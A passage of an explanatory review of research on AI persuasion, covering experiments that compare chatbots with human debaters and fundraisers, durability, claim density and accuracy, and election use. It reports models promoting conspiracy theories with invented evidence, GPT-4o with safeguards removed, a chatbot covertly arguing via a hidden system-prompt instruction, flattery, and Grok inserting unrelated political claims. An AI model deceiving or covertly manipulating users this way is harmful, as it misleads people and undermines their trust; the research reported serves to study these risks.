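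The coached debaters' persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7). The comparable gap before coaching, in the first experiment alone, was 6.0 points. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers restricted it to human writing speed and message length.

The experiments may have put human persuaders at a disadvantage in other ways. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which also stopped people from inserting prepared paragraphs. People couldn't start typing until the persuadee had replied, either. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the persuadee's values or attentive questions, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This gives some reason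 to doubt that the focus on policy held people back by rewarding facts over human strengths such as storytelling and listening.

The larger limits concern who talked to whom, and how. All the conversations were in text, whereas canvassers usually meet people in person, where a friendly manner or a respected position may count for more. The researchers cite earlier experiments that found little benefit from replacing text with video in political messages, but those experiments don't show whether meeting in person matters. The persuaders were also strangers to the persuadees, and people may give more weight to two sentences from a friend or their doctor than to a page from a stranger. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might have done better than the experts in these experiments. As usual, the persuadees were paid volunteers, and many took part several times.

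### Petitions and donations

A model that changes more opinions than a person does will not necessarily collect more signatures or money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 14,779 British adults. Models tried to persuade each participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs on farms. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on the petition website and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

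In the first experiment, people who talked with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral chat. They also gave the organization about 8 pence more of their bonus. The second experiment used newer models and instructions designed to get people to act, and the effect on signing was 19.7 points.

These experiments had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared their results with those of earlier petition experiments. They found that the models' effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and messaging campaigns. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of models and people would be, because the earlier experiments used different petitions, participants and procedures.

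The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the second, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for instructions that let the model combine all the strategies.

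One experiment had only 15 conditions to compare and the other only eight, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. They also compared versions of the chatbot rather than individuals, so they don't show whether people whose attitudes changed were more likely to sign than people whose attitudes didn't.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference in these petition experiments. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. The congestion-charge campaign's chatbot might likewise fail to get the resident's signature but get her neighbour's, even though the neighbour is already in favour and has hardly changed opinion. A campaign that needs signatures may therefore need a different chatbot from a campaign that needs converts, and it could choose the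 wrong one if it relies on experiments that measure only attitudes.

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used donations to test whether the AI's lead over experts on attitude scales extended to behaviour. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, with the same prizes as before. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve in practice. After the conversation, each persuadee could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

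People who talked with Claude gave 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus (interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence, than a control group that had chatted about something else. People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 points more than the control group (1.5 to 11.6). The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1). The researchers describe Claude as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from very small to more than half of Claude's. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

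The stakes were far lower than in the canvassers' usual work. Participants could donate from a bonus that a researcher had just given them, whereas AppcoUK had collected £824,297 of donors' own money for Save the Children from 22,583 people, or about £36 each. A canvasser's skills may matter more when the request is for a larger sum.

Models also have some advantage in written appeals, where the writer cannot respond to the reader. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed 1,300 people short social media posts for six cancer charities and let them keep or donate a ten-cent bonus. Posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than posts by human writers in both experiments. The human writers were people with academic training in behavioural science in one experiment and laypeople with a financial incentive in the other, so the study did not compare GPT-4.5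 with professional fundraisers.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers who had tested the debaters and canvassers invited all their persuadees back. Those who returned included 2,782 people from the three experiments on attitudes, who rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but by only 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

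The AI had kept 14 percent of its original effect and the human persuaders 5 percent. Both percentages are rough, because so little was left to measure, but they give no sign that the AI's effect faded faster. Faster fading was reasonable to expect, because the AI's long, almost instant replies may have left people less time to think of objections, and attitudes adopted without much thought tend not to last.

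Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain the 1.9 points that remained long afterwards, so at least part of the original change was probably real. The follow-up can't show how much of the lost 11 points was politeness and how much was people drifting back to their old views.

Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues still measured 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect after one month. If an effect kept losing 60 percent of its strength every month, about 1 percent would remain after five months and practically nothing after ten. If the two sets of experiments are comparable, most of the fading must therefore happen in the first weeks, with a small remainder that lasts much longer. However, they used different models, instructions and issues, so this is only a plausible interpretation. Changes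 in factual beliefs can also persist. According to Caffier and colleagues, conversations with a language model in a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for two months.

The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the researchers gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither those who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. A charity still has the money from the first conversation, but a fading effect is a bigger problem for the congestion-charge campaign, which needs residents persuaded in spring to keep their new opinion until the referendum.

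## What makes a language model persuasive, and does it matter whether what it says is true?

A campaign can try to make its chatbot more persuasive by using a larger model, training it to persuade, giving it details about each resident, or rewriting its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested all four changes in their 2025 experiments on British political issues. The baseline effects were mostly between 6 and 11 points on the 100-point scale.

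| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more candidate replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
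| Details about the persuadee | 0.4 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |

### Size and training

Researchers measure a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it before post-training. The models in these experiments differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase came with a gain of 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1), so each further gain of that size would take about ten times as much computation as the one before.

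The clearest evidence for this comes from models that the researchers post-trained identically for conversation, among which a tenfold increase in scale added 1.8 points. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own undisclosed methods, scale made no reliable difference (0.3 points, −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates suggest those models were about five and twelve times its scale, respectively. In a direct comparison, it was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two versions had roughly the same scale, so the researchers attribute the difference to newer post-training. They estimate that even 100 times as much computation would add slightly less than 3.5 points.

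The researchers also tried to train models specifically for persuasion. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This had no detectable effect on persuasiveness.

A second method worked better. The researchers trained a separate version of GPT-4o, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations whose outcomes they knew, so that it could predict from an unfinished conversation how far the persuadee's opinion would move. Suppose the resident types that the congestion charge would hurt poorer drivers. The persuading model writes 12 or 20 candidate replies, depending on the experiment. The replies differ because the model picks its words partly by chance. One might concede the point and describe a discount, and another might cite figures on who drives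 into the centre. The reward model scores each candidate, and the software sends the resident the one with the highest score. The process repeats each time she answers.

This method leaves the persuading model unchanged, so a campaign can use it with a commercial model it cannot retrain. It was most useful for open models, which anyone can download and modify. In an earlier version of the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. All the candidates for a reply also followed the same persuasion strategy, and a reward model that could choose between strategies might do better.

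*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the result on fine-tuning. In the study, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Fine-tuning a version of Llama 3.1 8B on persuasive arguments increased its standardized effect by 0.30. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the stronger of two arguments, added nothing. However, the researchers had earlier trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, so some of the gain may have come from undoing the effect of that training on its writing. GPT-4's texts also changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, which suggests that this set-up was poor at detecting persuasion. The result is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning would help a chatbot that already argues competently.

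### Tailoring the argument to the person

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the conversation. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations paired with these details, and gave the details to the reward model. The last two methods also used age, gender, education and party. Personalization added 0.4 points on average (0.2 to 0.6), and none of the methods added more than 1 point.

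This is much less than the debates run by Salvi and colleagues would suggest, perhaps because GPT-4 had to be so brief in them. In a longer conversation, the resident reveals her objections as she goes, and a chatbot can respond to them without being given information about her beforehand. Personalization also helps only if different people respond to different arguments. If a figure on bus journeys persuades drivers and cyclists about equally, knowing which of them is reading doesn't help.

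In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Verberne, 2026), an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendations on everyday decisions. The results suggest that people were more inclined to follow the assistant than the expert, even when the assistant had no personal details about them.

### Facts and other strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others named a strategy:

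- give many facts and pieces of evidence;
- tell stories;
- say that similar people agree;
- appeal to the listener's own moral values;
- draw out the listener's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing;
- use the rhetoric of parliamentary debates.

The last prompt described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

The prompt that asked for facts was the most persuasive, at 2.3 points above the basic prompt, and the next best was 1.4 points above it. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, although both have a record of success when people use them. They may work less well when a language model uses them, so the result doesn't show that human canvassers should stop using them.

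To find out why facts worked, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in 91,000 conversations. "Traffic in the centre fell by a fifth" would count, whether or not it is true, but "a decent city looks after its children" would not. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt produced more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 for the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims per conversation explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions of the chatbot, and 75 percent among commercial models.

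The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model answer objections more directly or sound more serious. Among the open models, the reward model increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, so most of the gain probably came from some other quality of the chosen replies.

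### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is the strongest test of the claim-density account. Elite debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore instructed one version of the AI to write messages as short as the debaters' and delayed each message by about 92 seconds.

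The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6), and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The people it tried to persuade stayed about as long (6.4 turns compared with 6.5), so early departures don't explain why it lost its lead.

Ratings from the people being persuaded support the same conclusion. They rated the AI's arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower each, out of 100. They rated their enjoyment of the conversation and how understood they felt 6 to 7 points lower, but the AI seemed more humanlike to them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect.

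The restriction reduced speed, length and claims together, so it's unclear from this alone which of them mattered. When the researchers compared words and claims in one statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. In an earlier quiz experiment, emphatic words such as "absolutely" partly explained a model's advantage over people, but here the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders.

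The results for the human debaters don't fully fit this account. Even after coaching led them to make more claims, they made fewer than five per conversation. They were still as persuasive as the restricted AI, which made 12, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive. The researchers estimate that people were 1.4 points more persuasive than the AI for a given number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

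### Why more claims might persuade

A persuader who makes more claims might change more minds for at least three reasons. Each claim may persuade the listener a little. A longer list may also be more likely to contain the one fact that matters to a particular listener. The resident may not care about air quality but change her mind when she hears that hospital staff on night shifts would be exempt. Or she may check none of the claims and assume that a case with 37 of them must be strong. The experiments with debaters do not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a campaign with few good facts could succeed by padding its messages only if the number of claims is itself persuasive.

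Research on conspiracy theories gives some support to the idea that finding the right fact matters most. Much of this work began with a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which believers described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for accepting it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other. These effects are unusually large for beliefs that many psychologists had thought facts could hardly change.

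Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment, removing one possible cause at a time. With the original method, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, it told more stories and used more analogies, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

In another version, the AI was told to keep its replies as short as possible. This cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and from about 26 claims to 18, yet belief still fell by 13.8 points. If each claim added 0.30 points to the effect, as in the political experiments, having 8.5 fewer claims would have reduced it by about 2.6 points. But given the interval for the difference, a reduction of more than 1.5 points is unlikely. The comparison is rough, because the two studies covered different subjects and counted claims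 differently. In a second experiment, a single message written for the individual was about 79 percent as effective as a whole conversation (58 to 101 percent).

The participants had already told the AI why they believed the theory, so it could answer those reasons immediately. A chatbot that doesn't know why the resident opposes the congestion charge has to try more arguments. That would explain why facts were essential in both kinds of experiment but their number seemed to matter less for conspiracy theories. A better test would vary the number of claims while keeping them equally relevant.

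### Does a model work out what the listener thinks?

A skilled human persuader might ask questions, then choose arguments to suit the answers. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game to test whether o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, could do this. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want.

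The persuader in the game tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems and the speed of their development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener is missing four of them. The listener keeps to a proposal the persuader doesn't want if told nothing, and switches to another unwanted one if told everything. To win, the persuader must reveal two particular facts and hold back others. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and in the rest it had to ask.

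The listener in the first experiment was a program that responded only to relevant facts and volunteered nothing. When o3 could see the program's knowledge and preferences, it won 65 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for human persuaders. When o3 had to ask about them, it won only 6 percent, no better than chance, while humans won 29 percent. The humans asked more questions and revealed fewer facts than o3 did.

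This weakness mattered much less when the listeners were people. In the third experiment, listeners chose according to their own preferences. When persuaders had to ask listeners about their preferences, o3 won 43 percent of games and human persuaders won 37 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, o3 asked less than one question per game but revealed about five facts, roughly twice as many as the humans did. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade effectively without planning around what the listener believes. This fits both the claim-density account and the small benefit of personalization.

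However, o3 did much better in the third experiment, when it could see what the listener knew and wanted, winning 94 percent of games compared with 54 percent for humans. The 94 percent comes from only 18 games, and o3's improvement is less certain if the researchers include games they had planned to exclude. Still, the result suggests that knowing what someone wants from a particular decision may be more useful than the demographic details campaigns usually hold. Newer models may also be better at asking listeners what they know and want.

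Flattery may help too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success when advisers tried to change people's answers to reasoning questions. Their analysis doesn't establish that flattery caused the success.

Claim density also seems to be a poor guide to what makes people act, since facts about the issue were the weakest strategy in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Claude did rely on facts in the fundraising experiment, but persuadees rated it 15 points higher than the canvassers for helping them form a concrete plan to give, compared with 10 points higher for information about the effect of a donation. However, they rated it higher on all seven strategies the researchers asked about, which may reflect a general sense of having been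 convinced.

### More persuasive, less accurate

A model that tries to supply as many facts as possible may supply some that are false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent did.

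Accuracy was lower in the settings that persuaded most. With the information prompt, 62 percent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The reward model made the open models more persuasive and reduced their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning increased accuracy by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive.

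To estimate what a campaign could achieve by combining the best settings, the researchers also used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These changed opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They averaged 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 in the average conversation, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent overall.

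The false claims could have caused the extra persuasion or been a by-product of making so many claims. To find out, the researchers told one large open model to invent information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Comparing all the conditions in the study gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive.

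False claims do not seem to make a persuader less effective either, because listeners rarely notice them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

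People are better at judging whether to follow an AI adviser when they can find out whether it was right. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss questions about topics such as physics and probability with an AI adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell good advisers from bad ones, and were persuaded 67 percent of the time by an adviser that was always right and 21 percent of the time by one that was always wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 38 percent of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time. Even participants who noticed errors could not tell whether the adviser was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them. The resident also lacks this feedback, because nobody shows her the correct answers after she talks to the campaign's chatbot.

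### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If listeners can't recognize false claims, a model should be able to spread a false belief about as well as it can correct one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, and could invent evidence unless its instructions required the truth. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

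| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Change after arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be truthful, GPT-4o was about as effective at increasing belief in the theories as at reducing it. Its usual safeguards made little difference, because the standard version agreed to promote the theories 97 percent of the time. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them, and more of the information was new to them. The experiments had no control group, but in *Just the Facts* a conversation about an unrelated topic reduced belief by only 1.4 points,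 so the conversations about the theories probably caused most of the changes in belief.

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against a theory changed their belief in it by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often left people thinking that there might be some truth to it.

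In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the effect of promoting a theory by almost two-thirds but left the effect of arguing against it about the same. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory as instructed. In these conversations, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was 64 percent of the standard model's, although the share of its claims that were false dropped from 23 to 6 percent.

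A model instructed to be truthful could still mislead people with true statements. It can say truthfully that governments have paid for experiments in changing the weather and have kept other programmes secret, then leave the listener to conclude that airliners are spraying the public with chemicals. Checking each sentence would not catch this. The instruction would probably restrict the congestion-charge campaign even less, because there are true facts on both sides and the campaign's chatbot can leave out the ones that help its opponents.

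The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which usually did not promote the theories when instructed to. It promoted them in 21 percent of those conversations, refused in 16 percent and argued against the theory in most of the rest. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models followed the instruction in 88 to 97 percent of conversations. Of the claims they made to promote a theory, 41 percent of Claude's were false, compared with 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. Claude had the largest effect of the three with the smallest share of false claims, which is further evidence that a persuader gains little by making more false claims. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can build a capable model that usually resists such instructions, but the usual safeguards at the time did not guarantee this resistance.

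Immediate corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Belief also fell below its starting level after the correction in the second experiment. But in everyday life, people who have been misled seldom hear a rebuttal within minutes, and the source of the falsehood seldom admits to it.

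People were also more cautious about repeating the theories than about believing them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After participants heard the case against a theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After they heard the case for it, that proportion rose by only about 9 points with either Claude or Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Nobody published the posts, so the experiment measured only what people said they would share. Concern for reputation would not stop someone from voting on a false belief, because ballots are secret.

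## Do the effects found in experiments occur in ordinary use?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot about a topic the researchers had chosen. The congestion-charge campaign has no such control over voters. Its chatbot can change the resident's vote only if she starts a conversation about the charge, concentrates enough to follow the argument, accepts it, and still holds her new opinion on the day of the referendum.

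The losses at each step compound. Suppose the campaign advertises its chatbot to 500,000 voters and 1% of them talk to it. If support among those 5,000 people is 13 percentage points higher right after the conversation but only 5 points higher a month later, the campaign has gained 250 supporters. A survey experiment that measured support right after a conversation with the same chatbot would find an effect of 13 points.

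### Voters during election campaigns

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin's team tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. According to Simon, voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a chatbot that supported a leading candidate chosen at random. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, even before the 2024 contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that such dialogues "can meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions".

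The effects on Americans were fairly small. In the *Peer Review File* published with the article, a referee described the results in an early draft as shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots had moved people by 8 to 13 points on British policy issues, but most Americans probably had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris. Another referee noted that a supporter who goes from 100 to 98 has not conceded much, and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not occur in real political environments, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

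Simon reports that these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do. Experiments that compared chatbots and advertisements directly have had mixed results. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments with more than 10,000 people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher raised support for in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about the same amount, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. But in the later benchmark of frontier models by Chen and colleagues, every chatbot was more persuasive than the advertisement. Those chatbots were newer, and they wrote more than twice as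 much in a typical conversation as the ones in the earlier experiments.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite this as a blatant example of something a company could do more subtly. They designed their experiment to measure how much a subtle attempt would influence people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes.

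The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, a voice mode and a phone app, then emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, and 3,160 of those who did took part in the main experiment. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to complete tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip, to get them used to it. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the service rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

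The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, they added a hidden instruction to the chatbot's system prompt. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or a similar subject, the model was to add one or two sentences arguing against the participant's view of universal basic income. It was to do so at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them had one overtly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

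| Unit | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a hypothetical ballot | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt conversation looks about ten times as effective as the covert one in the first two rows and about twenty times as effective in the third. The third comparison is the least reliable. Counting people only as for or against discards most of the information in their answers, and the covert effect on the ballot could easily be zero. Even in standard deviations, the covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point in the eight weeks and gave no clear sign that one was building.

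### Why the covert arguments had so little effect

One reason is that many people in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to see at least one, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics about money to everyone's app. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, although the researchers were paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

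The people who saw no argument dilute the average effect, and it is possible to correct for this. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60 percent partly because some mentions did not argue that side.) If the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the argument, the whole effect came from those who did:

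effect among people who heard the argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. If rarity alone explained the difference, the covert group's average would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, not 0.034.

The arguments were also much shorter. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that named it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. A passing remark in a discussion of someone's household budget leaves little room for evidence, and none for answering objections unless the person takes up the subject. Hearing a few more such remarks did not seem to increase the effect. Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to raise basic income. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations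 as the bottom third, but their attitudes did not change by a larger amount.

Some of the covert effect had probably faded by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the previous 24 hours, it was 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 after the same correction. These people were not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive. Participants answered the questions minutes after the overt conversation, so its effect had little time to fade, and some of it may have been politeness. The 0.36 SD figure therefore probably overstates the longer-term effect of one such conversation.

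Another test on the same service suggests that concealment was not the main obstacle. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it was instructed to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. A chatbot can therefore persuade people without disclosing its aim, but it seems to need a conversation about the subject.

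### What users noticed

Few commercial users would expect a chatbot to argue with them about basic income while they planned a budget, whereas the participants had at least agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive material. Even so, the covert group rated the chatbot only slightly worse than the control group did. They were 0.13 SD more inclined to say that it was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased. Their willingness to recommend it and their willingness to keep using it were each 0.11 SD lower.

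The hidden instruction's effects on what people thought of the chatbot were all small, but each was more than three times as large as its effect on their attitudes to basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers. However, the group's overall trust in the chatbot did not fall, and its members sent about as many messages as everyone else. Because the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot regularly, the experiment can't show whether dissatisfied users would have left.

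### How often politics comes up

Basic income was a favourable topic for a covert campaign because many everyday conversations are about money and work. Only 0.3 percent of conversations on the service were about immigration and 0.04 percent about abortion, so a campaign on either subject would have had far fewer opportunities to influence users.

Commercial services show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. On Election Day, more than 5 percent of conversations were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

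These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever discuss an election with a chatbot could be much larger. People who have ten conversations a week will have 200 in the twenty weeks before a vote. If 0.5 percent of those concern the election, each person will have one such conversation on average. But a minority of politically engaged people probably have most of them, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's attitudes tend to be the hardest to change.

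The resident's referendum may be an exception. Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. Voters often know little about these contests. Someone who asks for a recommendation has also already completed the first two steps by starting the conversation and paying attention to the answer.

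### The cost of getting someone to talk

A campaign that can't wait for people to raise its topic has to pay to reach them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, a distinction they take from the political scientist John Zaller, and calculate what a campaign would pay for both:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ increase in that person's probability of supporting the policy

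Researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics, to find out how much each conversation would cost. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. In their first experiment, support was still about 5 percentage points higher a month after a conversation, so the cost per persuaded voter was $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74. Offering people a dollar to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific reduced it to $48.

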